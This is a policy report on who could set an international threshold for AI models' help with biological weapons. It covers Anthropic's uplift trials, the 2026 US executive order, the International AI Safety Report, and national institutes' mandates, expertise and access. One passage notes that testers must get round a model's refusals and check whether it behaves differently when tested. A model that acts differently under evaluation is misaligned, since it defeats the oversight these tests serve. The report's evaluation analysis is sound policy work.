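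With six teams, this is weak evidence. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, the teams without specialists would take the top two places one time in five. The result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but a single unusually good team could have changed it. The experts who graded the work estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, about 36 times as long. That figure does not come from a comparison group, and the teams produced plans rather than working treatments.

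Anthropic responded to the uncertainty with extra safeguards. New filters on Fable 5 detect requests for advanced biological research and pass them to an older, less capable model, and the company is rolling out access to the full biological abilities for vetted users. Anthropic's best judgement was that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it acted more cautiously than that judgement required. A government would miss these measures if it looked only at the judgement, and might assume the model had crossed the threshold if it looked only at the measures.

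Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision after the company's experts write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. The company also draws on outside testers' findings when it makes decisions about risk and release. In a case this close, a published second opinion from an institute would have been especially valuable, more so if the institute had run its own trial with people instead of reviewing the company's.

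### The American executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created another way for the US government to see models before release. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

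The length of that access was controversial. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted only 14.

The order also requires a threshold for deciding which models count as covered. Officials must set it using classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached it. A biological threshold would need much the same things, an agreed test and a named person to apply it. But the order's threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was unremarkable at hacking but gave substantial help with biological weapons.

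The order gives CAISI no named role, though it requires consultation with the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, which houses CAISI. BGR Group notes that the May draft left the secretary out of the consultation. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the framework. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that the framework may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. CAISI can therefore continue to run biological tests under its own agreements, but a developer that takes part in the new framework doesn't have to submit its model for one.

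The order could be extended to biology, but other countries, such as Britain or Japan, couldn't apply the resulting threshold because they wouldn't be allowed to see it. Thirty days is also too short for a laboratory trial like Hong's, which ran for eight weeks, so officials would have to rely on question sets and computer tasks.

### Where access falls short

The version of a model that an institute tests may differ from the one the developer releases. The version of o1 that the two institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adjusted their software to work around these faults, but they warned that a better version might score higher and that their results applied only to the version they had tested. A model that scores just below a threshold in such a test could be above it by release.

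Getting the final version would solve this problem only if the institute also had enough time to test it. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with Mythos 5, even though it owned the model. It ran its trials with people on an earlier version trained without the usual refusals. It did not directly compare that version with the final one, though it expected the relevant abilities to be broadly similar. An institute could also start a long trial on an early version, then test both that version and the final one with a short set of questions. If the final version scored much higher, the institute would know that the trial's result was out of date.

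Short test periods are a problem across the field. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that testers sometimes work under significant time constraints. In the hacking part of the o1 test, UK AISI said it didn't have enough time to find the limit of what the model could do. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure, so developers face this problem too. A short test can still show that a model has an ability, but if the model scores low, the testers may simply have run out of time. Institutes with brief access should therefore be much slower to clear a model than to raise a concern about it.

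Outsiders also see little of the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that developers already share many details of their tests with national institutes, and argues that a wider group of reviewers should see more of them. Without such details, outsiders can only assess the documentation. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a research centre at the Norwegian institute Simula, reviews how transparent and verifiable the documentation is, but the reviewers did not test the models.

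The published biological tests of unreleased models come from only two of the Network's ten members, Britain and the United States. To use a shared threshold, the other eight will need their own access to such models or will have to rely on what those two can tell them. Developers may reasonably refuse to give ten governments an unreleased model, since each additional copy or account increases the risk of theft or a leak.

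The agreements could more easily allow an institute to share its verdict. A standard clause in each one could let the institute tell other members which version of the model it tested, how long it had for testing, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the model was above the threshold, below it, or too close to the threshold to tell. This would not reveal the test questions or give anyone else access to the model. To protect commercial secrets, the institute could wait until the day of release to share these details. CAISI would need separate permission to share anything from classified tests, but for other results the main obstacle would be the contract, which the developer and the institute can change without a new treaty or law.

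## How the International AI Safety Report treats biological risk

Most governments cannot see the results of the biological tests that Britain and the United States run on unreleased models, so they depend on published research. The *International AI Safety Report* is the main attempt to review that research for governments. It finds good evidence that AI models know a lot of biology relevant to weapons, but much weaker evidence about how far this knowledge helps anyone make a weapon. The report does not recommend policies, so it could not set a biological threshold even if the evidence were stronger.

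### Who writes the report, and under what rule

Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the British government started the work. The first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with a shorter update in October 2025. The chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. UK AISI runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

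More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a full draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so developers could comment on an assessment of their own products. The writers considered all the comments but decided the final text themselves.

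The 2026 edition lists panel members from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. Nine of the Network's ten members are on the list. The United States is not, although it nominated a Department of Commerce official for the January 2025 edition. Both editions list China and India, which do not belong to the Network.

The Network's members test models and develop methods for testing them, whereas the International AI Safety Report only reviews what others have published. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

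Both full editions state that they make no specific policy recommendations, and the panel gives only technical feedback. A biological threshold calls for extra safeguards or a halt, so recommending one would break this rule. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published at the launch of the 2026 edition, quotes Bengio, the report's chair, as saying that an international agreement is in countries' "rational interest", but he was speaking as a researcher rather than as chair.

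The International AI Safety Report describes thresholds that others have set, which the rule allows. The rule also allows estimates of how much a model raises a novice's chance of success. The Forecasting Research Institute helped produce numerical forecasts of AI capabilities for the 2026 edition, but the report gives no comparable estimate for biological attacks, probably because the evidence is too thin.

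### What the writers claimed, from 2025 to 2026

The January 2025 edition made the boldest claims. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) stated that language models could produce better plans for biological and chemical weapons than people with a relevant PhD. The claim relied on OpenAI's tests of o1, in which reviewers rated the model's plans above the experts' 72% of the time. They also preferred its laboratory instructions to those of people with PhDs 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4.

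Bengio also wrote that the evidence suggested AI was increasing the risk by helping both novices and experts. The claim about novices had less support. OpenAI had not tested how useful o1 was to novices. Earlier tests had found that models helped novices gather information and plan faster than with the internet alone, but several other studies had found no significant improvement in the plans. Nobody had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work when following a model's instructions, and the edition acknowledged that there was therefore substantial debate about how credible the risk was.

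The writers finished the edition on 5 December 2024, and before it came out, OpenAI announced much better results for its next model, o3. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the team assessed the risks.

Models were more capable by October 2025, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They wrote that AI systems "could soon" help users develop biological weapons, and called the evidence "limited and contested". Many of the studies had no peer review or independent replication. But the summary at the start of the same chapter makes a stronger claim than the text supports, stating that AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological threats.

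*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, separated what models know from how much danger they add. Bengio and colleagues were confident about what models know, since models now matched or exceeded experts on many tests of relevant knowledge. They found "substantial uncertainty" about the added danger and described the evidence of uplift as mixed. One recent trial had found that models helped people a lot. Earlier trials had found little or no effect, but they were small, their participants may not have been typical, and they used models that were soon out of date.

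As models improved, the International AI Safety Report became more certain about what models know but more tentative about how much they help novices. The January 2025 edition said the evidence suggested that this help was already raising the risk. A year later, Bengio and colleagues concluded that models may give substantially more help than the internet alone, but that larger studies would have to confirm this. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit on its main measure, came out the same month, too late for them to consider.

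No further update on biology appears to have come out since. In September 2026 the Kenyan newspaper The Standard still treated the February edition as current, in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. The report therefore does not cover Claude Mythos 5, the model that Anthropic had difficulty showing was below its threshold for novel weapons.

In July, a separate panel set up by the United Nations published a preliminary report covering topics from education to human rights. Bengio and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel, and a fuller report is due next year. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the panel's view that the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI's capabilities and risks "remain embryonic".

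### Where two of the claims come from

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk next to sources from AI companies. According to the October update, these are anything a company published and preprints with at least half of their authors at for-profit AI companies. In the 2026 edition's section on biological and chemical risks, 18 of the 81 works cited have an asterisk.

That is less than a quarter, but the figure understates the companies' role. The rule leaves out journal articles by company staff, such as the 2021 *Nature* paper on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. It also leaves out the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The section relies on company sources for some of its most important evidence, including a graph of language models catching up with experts that uses only data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

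The section's best-known claim is that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. It comes from the preprint that introduced the Virology Capabilities Test. The preprint does not have the asterisk that the report uses for company sources, so the result does not rely on OpenAI's own reporting. However, three of the preprint's nine authors gave informal comments on the report's 2026 edition.

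This claim has grown stronger with repetition. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared models with 94% of "tested subject experts". The February edition dropped the word "tested". *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary published the same day, described the result as a leap to "tacit, hands-on knowledge" that once took years in a laboratory, although o3 had only answered questions about experiments.

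The International AI Safety Report also claims that, compared with the internet alone, models without safeguards gave people "substantial assistance" with harmless stand-ins for one stage of making a weapon. This claim matters more for a threshold than the first, and its only source is Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4. Bengio and colleagues call this a "real-world" uplift study, but their definition of such a study doesn't require laboratory work.

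Elsewhere in the section, the International AI Safety Report cites the same Anthropic document for the statement that testing found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the company's threshold. The two findings are compatible, because a model can help a lot with an exercise while its developer remains unsure whether it would help enough with a real attempt. But a reader who saw only the first finding would probably think Anthropic had found that the model reached the threshold.

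One claim therefore rests on an outside study and the other on a developer's account of its own product. Neither comes from a government institute, and the section cites no biological test of a language model published by an institute itself. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out just after the cut-off for evidence. But the American institute's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had been public for about a year, and they would have given readers a government's measurements to compare with the companies'.

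### Knowledge, skill and specialised tools

Bengio and colleagues present both sides of the argument about whether knowledge is enough to make a biological weapon, without choosing between them. Some experts think that novices would still struggle to get equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. The 2026 edition cites three works for this view, and two of them, a book and an article on the practical expertise needed for biological weapons, date from 2014. These older works are good evidence that practical skill used to be a serious barrier, but they predate models that can give advice over video, so they can't show whether such models have lowered it.

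Bengio and colleagues write that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, meaning practical expertise that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. Their main example is a virology test, which shows that models can put some of this expertise into words, but nobody in the test tried to learn from the models.

Experts also disagree about whether AI mostly makes skilled people more efficient or lets unskilled people do new things. The tests don't settle this, partly because they use the word "novice" differently. The January 2025 edition typically uses it for someone with at most a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject. It notes that some tests instead use members of the public and others don't define the word. A biology graduate would count as a novice in one study but not in another, so a threshold about novices needs to define the word.

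Much of the section is about specialised tools rather than chatbots. Scientists use these models, which are trained on biological data, to predict or design molecules. Bengio and colleagues count them as general-purpose AI if people can adapt them to many tasks. In 2025, researchers used one to design a substantially modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Many designs from such tools don't work, and someone has to make and test them to find out which do.

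Biological AI tools have far fewer safeguards than chatbots. One study found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any. Another study, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore had high potential for misuse and was free for anyone to copy.

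Chatbots and specialised tools are also becoming harder to separate, because developers are adding chat interfaces and AI agents that run the tools for the user. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that using these combinations still took technical knowledge. A year later there was still little research on how much easier they make the tools to use. A chatbot could therefore score below a chatbot-only threshold and still enable a novice to use a design tool that would otherwise be too difficult. Evaluators generally test one tool at a time, and the 2026 edition says their results could either overstate or understate the risk.

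The January 2025 edition is the more useful of the two on knowledge boundaries. It explains that a filter can't easily separate a design tool's dangerous outputs from its useful ones, because the same output may serve both purposes. Some developers have instead left dangerous data out of training. But other researchers have then added such data back for beneficial work, so a developer that publishes its model can't make this kind of boundary permanent.

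### Safeguards as evidence, and benefits to research

In 2025, three companies released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. This was the only highlight about biology in the International AI Safety Report's press release. Whether the safeguards are evidence of risk depends on why the companies added them. OpenAI and Anthropic did so as a precaution, as the last section described, but Google DeepMind had found something specific, because its model had set off an early warning.

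A precautionary decision may reflect a dangerous model or just an imprecise test, so it is weak evidence of how much the model helps anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe the companies' decisions accurately in the biology section and include the companies' own caveats. The summary of the 2026 edition leaves out some of this detail and refers only to "multiple developers" who could not rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons.

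The International AI Safety Report also takes the benefits of AI in biology seriously. Many of the abilities it treats as risks are useful for developing medicines and diagnosing disease. A tool that predicts how a virus will evolve, for example, could help scientists prepare vaccines in advance. The report describes a difficult choice for governments between restricting open biological tools and supporting their development, but doesn't resolve it. It doesn't estimate how much research would be lost under stricter safeguards, so a government can't use it to judge whether a given threshold would be worth that loss.

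Some of the evidence for benefits also comes from developers. The 2026 edition states that AI "co-scientists" can now support leading researchers and rediscover unpublished findings, and both works it cites for this have the asterisk that marks developer sources. The University of Virginia commentary accepts most of the edition's claims about risk but is sceptical about co-scientists.

### Criticisms and replies

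*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the January 2025 edition for concentrating on technical ways to reduce risk, and argues that making AI reliable is not the same as making it safe. The argument also applies to biological risk, though the paper is not about biology. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests is only one obstacle to an attacker, along with controls on materials and a health system that detects outbreaks early.

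The 2026 edition partly addresses this criticism. It has a new section on making society more resilient, and its biology section discusses screening orders for synthetic DNA, better disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and medicines that work against many viruses. These measures would help even if nobody could agree on a threshold, and they would also help against natural outbreaks.

The reliance on developers' own tests is harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI's help with weapons, or publish the results, may break national security laws or international treaties, and that governments classify much of the relevant data. Companies also report their tests in varying detail and withhold some results. This explains why there are so few independent studies, but readers still can't know whether an outside team would have got the same result as Anthropic.

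The 2026 writing group includes researchers from both sides of the debate, so a bias in either direction is less likely, though one might suspect people who work on AI risk of being too ready to find it. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, co-wrote a study that the edition cites for the view that AI makes these weapons somewhat easier to develop. Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, one of the three works cited for the sceptical view. This mix may also be why the section so often presents two views without saying which has better support, which is unhelpful to an official who has to choose.

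The University of Virginia commentary calls for laboratory studies of how much AI helps people, because governments need this evidence to make rules. Bengio and colleagues also want larger studies, but their job is to review research, not commission it. The Network's members could do more to fill this gap.

### What a threshold-setter can take from it

Governments can use the report as a starting point for negotiating a biological threshold. Advisers nominated by Britain, China, India and Kenya, among others, had a chance to comment on the same draft, so their governments should find it easier to agree on basic facts, such as that models do very well on written tests and that their effect on real attempts is uncertain. But no government has formally accepted the findings. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, its advisers or the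 governments that supported it.

The list of gaps may be more useful than the findings because it shows which studies to fund. The most important studies are larger trials with human participants and tests of several AI tools used together. The legal problems also affect how a government should word a threshold. If testers can't lawfully measure how much AI helps with a real weapon, the threshold has to refer to harmless stand-ins, and governments have to agree in advance on which stand-ins are close enough to the real task.

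The report can't supply the number that a threshold needs. The example threshold in the second section was a doubling of a novice's chance of success, but "substantial assistance" could mean an increase of 50% or a tripling. If better trials made an estimate possible, a future edition could include it. It still couldn't include a trigger for action, because the writers aren't allowed to recommend what should happen at a given level of uplift. The report also creates no duty, so a developer whose model matched its most worrying description would not have to change anything.

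Governments that act before the evidence is clear may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments could deal with it by setting a provisional threshold based on current evidence and agreeing to review it when each new edition of the report comes out, or sooner if a major trial reports its results. The report could then influence the threshold through its account of the evidence, without having to recommend one.

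## Whether AI institutes have the mandate and expertise to set a biological line

The International AI Safety Report cannot recommend a biological threshold, so some other body would have to set one. The Network's institutes are obvious candidates because they already test advanced models for their governments. But none of them has general responsibility for preventing biological attacks, and only the European AI Office can compel developers to act. The British institute has virologists and security clearances, but the British government has made a different body responsible for preventing biological weapons.

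### Four things a threshold-setter may need

A body that sets a biological threshold may need a biosecurity mandate, expertise in biology and weapons, the power to compel developers, and acceptance by the companies and governments that would have to follow it. A mandate makes the body accountable if the threshold turns out to be too loose. Expertise helps it tell a serious barrier from a trivial one. The power to compel lets it obtain a model for testing and make the developer act on the result. Acceptance matters most where no law applies, because a threshold then works only if companies choose to follow it.

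One body doesn't need all four. In road safety, engineers estimate how deaths rise with speed, politicians choose the limit, and the police measure how fast people drive. Somebody has to know how to work out a safe speed, but it doesn't have to be the police.

The table rates the Network's members on the public evidence.

| Member | Biosecurity mandate | Biological and weapons expertise | Power to compel | Acceptance |
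|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | Yes, in its own team | No | Partial: leading developers cooperate by choice |
| CAISI (US) | No | Partial: much of it comes from other agencies | No | Partial: leading developers cooperate, but it promotes US interests |
| European AI Office | Partial: covers risks from AI models only | Partial: some comes from outside | Yes | Partial: companies must comply to sell in the EU |
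| INESIA (France) | No | None apparent in its founding bodies | No | Untested |
| Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Kenya | None apparent | Little published | None apparent | Untested |

### Britain: expertise in one place, duties in another

When the British institute changed its name in February 2025, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Its first example was chemical and biological weapons, as quoted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. The institute has since built up a team for this work. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement from summer 2026, describes a team of virologists, bacteriologists, biosecurity experts, behavioural scientists and long-standing specialists in chemical and biological policy, working alongside software and machine learning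 engineers. An undated advertisement from the institute for someone to co-lead the team put its size at around 20.

The new virologist would design tests, judge which of a model's answers are scientifically meaningful and which only sound plausible, and advise on how strong evidence must be to inform policy. Anyone writing a threshold would need these skills. The job also requires Developed Vetting, a high-level security clearance for which applicants usually need about ten years of residence in Britain. This rules out many good virologists, but those who pass can work with secret information about weapons.

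The biosecurity mandate belongs to other parts of government. The UK government's July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), divides the work into 15 outcomes and names who leads on each. The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre (CPACC) leads on stopping states and other groups from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. The health, environment and foreign ministries share responsibility for reducing the spread of disease, the UK Health Security Agency runs disease surveillance, and the Ministry of Defence leads on forensic work to trace where a germ came from. The Cabinet Office coordinates the work.

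UK AISI appears under a different outcome, "responsible innovation", which belonged to the science ministry. The government lists the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* among the achievements there, next to guidance on protecting genetic data, and promises a second edition to help inform policy on the risks of combining AI and biology. The entry on preventing weapons does not mention the institute. This placement may understate the institute's influence, since its biologists work with policy teams across government and expect to work more with the security services. But it shows that the government treats the institute as a source of evidence and holds others responsible for prevention.

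Suppose UK AISI found that an unreleased model doubled a novice's chance of success. The institute would have no power to act on the result. CPACC would have the duty to prevent the weapon, but it has no published role in testing models. Ministers could ask the developer to wait. In July the government said it would look at options for a law to reduce risks from AI-enabled biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced further measures against AI risks in October. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quoted Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

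### What the AI Biosecurity Lab will do

The Cabinet Office announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026 as an independent non-profit organisation that will bring AI researchers and biologists together. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement doesn't give it the job of testing general-purpose models for misuse or setting thresholds.

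The lab will work with the three agencies that run Britain's main biosecurity laboratories, one for human health, one for animals and plants, and one for defence. According to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, the government owns and operates the centres and has announced more than £1.83 billion for them. The lab will therefore have close links to experts on dangerous diseases.

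The lab would still be an awkward choice to set a threshold because of its funding. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, mainly in credits for using their models. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. Up to two-thirds of the lab's announced resources would therefore come from companies that a biological threshold would bind. This is a reasonable way to fund vaccine research, which needs the companies' best models, but a body that decides when those models are too dangerous should not depend on the companies for its resources.

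The lab could still affect where a threshold belongs. In an earlier invented example, a model raised expected harm from 5 deaths a year to 9. If faster detection and treatment halved the deaths from a successful attack, expected harm with the model would fall to 4.5, slightly below the original 5. A government could then justify a looser capability threshold, but only once the treatments existed and had worked in practice. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds £65 million for surveillance and for treatments against priority diseases, which would also reduce the harm from natural outbreaks.

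### What CAISI borrows from the rest of the US government

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which mainly handles trade and industry. According to NIST, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told it in June 2025 to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. He also assigned it unclassified tests for national security risks, including biological ones. CAISI was to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies.

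This arrangement lets CAISI use expertise that it could not build itself. The task force its predecessor launched in November 2024 also included the National Institutes of Health, which carries out and funds medical research, and ten of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which have worked on biological defence for decades. CAISI can contribute its agreements with developers and its experience testing models, while specialists from the other agencies help write the tasks and judge the answers.

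The other agencies keep their own duties and powers. For example, to hold certain dangerous organisms or toxins, American laboratories must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, which can inspect them. CAISI has no comparable power over a developer whose model could help someone misuse such an organism.

CAISI's place in government also affects how others would see any threshold it set. NIST says that in the Network it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Every member presumably does the same for its own country, but most of the leading developers are American, so a loose threshold would benefit American companies more than most. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that overly strict rules could slow biomedical research, while weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse. An agency that weighs these risks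 against each other needs expertise in medicine and industry as well as weapons, and no single US agency has all of it.

### The European AI Office's powers, and INESIA's lack of them

Unlike the other institutes, the European AI Office has legal power over AI companies. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must test for that risk and reduce it. The law's preamble lists lower barriers to developing biological weapons as an example of such a risk. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents and run its own tests, if necessary with access to a model's source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk. If the risk is serious, the European Commission, which includes the Office, can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual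 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But the law doesn't say how much help with biology is too much. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. It asks them to define levels of risk for biological and other weapons, and to explain which levels they would accept. An official judging a new model will therefore start from the company's own threshold. If the Office repeatedly told companies that their thresholds were too loose, it could come close to setting a common threshold in practice, because each company would learn from the others' cases what the Office would tolerate.

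The Office would need strong biological evidence to order a recall, because the company would probably challenge the decision in court. It appears to get some of its expertise from outside, for instance from the consortium led by FAR.AI that is estimating biological risk. Its power also stops at the EU's borders. A company could avoid an order to restrict its model by not offering it in Europe, though it would give up a very large market.

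France's institute, INESIA, was launched in January 2025 as a partnership of four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science research institute, a measurement and testing laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. None of the four specialises in biology. The French secretariat for defence and national security helps steer INESIA and coordinates planning for biological and chemical attacks, so France has a ready link between its AI testers and people who know about weapons. INESIA does not appear to have published a biological test that uses this link.

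The other members are in a similar position. Japan's institute sits in a government-backed information technology agency, South Korea's in a research institute for electronics and telecommunications, and Singapore's in a university research centre. These hosts suit work on languages, agents and software, but each institute would need a partner elsewhere in its government to set a biological threshold.

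### The case for the institutes

The best argument for the institutes is that no other government bodies regularly test the most advanced models. Companies and private groups test them too, but companies have an interest in the result and private groups answer to no electorate. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement. The findings concerned hacking, not biology, but their quick release shows how fast a specialist body can respond if it already has the staff and contacts.

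Biosecurity agencies use AI. The UK Health Security Agency has tools that examine drug resistance in tuberculosis and predict whether strains of bird flu could jump to people. But using a specialised tool to study a pathogen is very different from measuring how much a chatbot helps a beginner. That requires testers to get the model's best performance, get round its refusals, check whether it behaves differently in tests, and compare people who have access to it with people who don't. An agency could learn to do this, but it would have to compete with the institutes and AI companies for the same scarce staff.

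Reid (2026) observes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* that the British government now tends to create AI bodies outside its existing departments. One likely reason is that technical staff want more freedom and higher pay than a department usually offers. UK AISI pays up to £145,000 a year, yet many of its staff turned down far larger offers from AI companies. A traditional health or defence agency might find it even harder to recruit.

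The institutes also have better access to secret intelligence. An academic group could run many of the same tests, but it could not easily see what intelligence agencies know about real attackers, such as how skilled they are and where their attempts have failed. Institute staff with the right clearance can use this information to choose realistic tasks. However, they may not be able to explain those choices to the Network's other members, which may make the improved tests harder for all ten governments to share.

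### Which objections survive

Relying on outside biologists doesn't disqualify an institute from setting a biological threshold, since most regulators rely on outside experts. It becomes a problem when the experts disagree and nobody at the institute can judge who is right. UK AISI has enough biologists of its own to avoid this problem, and CAISI can avoid it as long as the other agencies keep lending it good people. Most of the other members have published little evidence of having either their own biologists or a regular arrangement to borrow them, so they remain open to the objection that they don't understand their own thresholds.

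The British institute has £360 million of government backing, and the Treasury promised another £120 million in October. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The £360 million covers more than one year, so comparing it directly with CAISI's budget would exaggerate the gap. If it had to last six years, for example, it would come to about $80 million a year, or eight times CAISI's budget. Even that comparison understates American resources, because the laboratories that help CAISI have their own budgets.

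Members with unequal budgets could still agree on a threshold and share the cost of measuring models against it. But most institutes couldn't afford a laboratory trial with more than 600 people, the size needed to detect a doubling on the hardest tasks. Poorer members could repeat the cheaper tests and check the analysis of the expensive ones. They would still have to trust Britain or the United States on the most important evidence, so the objection partly holds.

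The hardest objection to answer is that the institutes depend on developers and their governments, and events in autumn 2026 strengthened it. In a letter published in September, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), this followed work with developers and the US government.

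Accounts of what happened differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testers outside the US. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. On either account, the Network's best-funded institute had no access to at least one leading model for a time. Asked about it, Narayan said a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

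Access came back within weeks, and developers benefit from the testing because the institute finds weaknesses they can fix. But a developer has less reason to cooperate with a body that might declare its model too dangerous to release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Its researchers also receive no information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Indian Express, so they can't easily check whether a developer has left dangerous material out of the training data.

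People also move between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and praised the new biosecurity lab on the company's behalf. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. There is no evidence that either connection affected a test, and selling the shares was the right precaution. But a body that sets thresholds would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a research body does.

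A law could require companies to give an institute access before they sell a model in its country. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such a power among the gaps in Britain's safeguards. The power would strengthen the British institute's position with companies that want British customers. It would not help much if the US government told a company to keep a model in the United States, so this objection still applies to every member except the United States.

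Both leading institutes changed their names and priorities in 2025, and Britain has also changed government since July 2026. Biology has remained part of their work through every change so far. Britain put biological weapons at the centre of its institute's new remit, Lutnick named biosecurity among CAISI's subjects, and the new British government increased its institute's funding. But a future government could drop the subject without repealing any law. An institute whose purpose can change with a minister seems poorly suited to maintaining a threshold that should last for years. A written threshold with a fixed review date would give the institutes' work more stability than their remits do.

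The Network has ten members, and China is not one of them, but the institutes can still test Chinese models. A British minister told Parliament in February 2025 that the UK institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and anyone can download a model whose developer publishes the weights. But Chinese developers have no reason to follow a threshold that their government had no part in writing. Once a capable model's weights are public, other countries can't withdraw them by setting a stricter threshold. China's absence is therefore a weak objection to the Network as a group of testers, but a decisive one to any claim that its threshold would be global.

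The Network could coordinate a biological threshold even though it began with a statement of intent and cannot bind its members. Governments already coordinate on biological weapons without a treaty through the Australia Group, where they agree informally on which materials and equipment need export controls, and each government enforces those controls through its own law. Most Network members lack a national law to enforce a threshold, and they would still need one under a treaty.

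### Other bodies that could set a threshold or share the work

Several international groups already deal with biological weapons or with tests of AI's biological abilities. Each has something that the institutes lack.

| Body | Who takes part | Role | Tests AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly all countries, including China | Bans biological weapons | No |
| Australia Group | 42 countries and the EU, without China | Coordinates export controls | No |
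| G7 bioweapons working group | The G7 governments | Discusses new threats and ways to reinforce the ban | No |
| NTI–Concordia AI working group | Experts from China, the EU, the UK and the US | Compares methods for testing AI's biological abilities | Its participants develop or run tests |

The Biological Weapons Convention has the best claim to define the harm. It bans biological agents and toxins unless they have a peaceful justification, whether or not the maker used AI, and China, Britain and the United States have all accepted it. But it has no inspectors and no permanent body of scientists to advise its members. Governments have been negotiating a science advisory mechanism as part of wider reforms. The UK government reported in July 2026 that negotiators had provisionally agreed on most proposals but still disagreed on some. Members normally decide by consensus, so one country can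 hold up the others.

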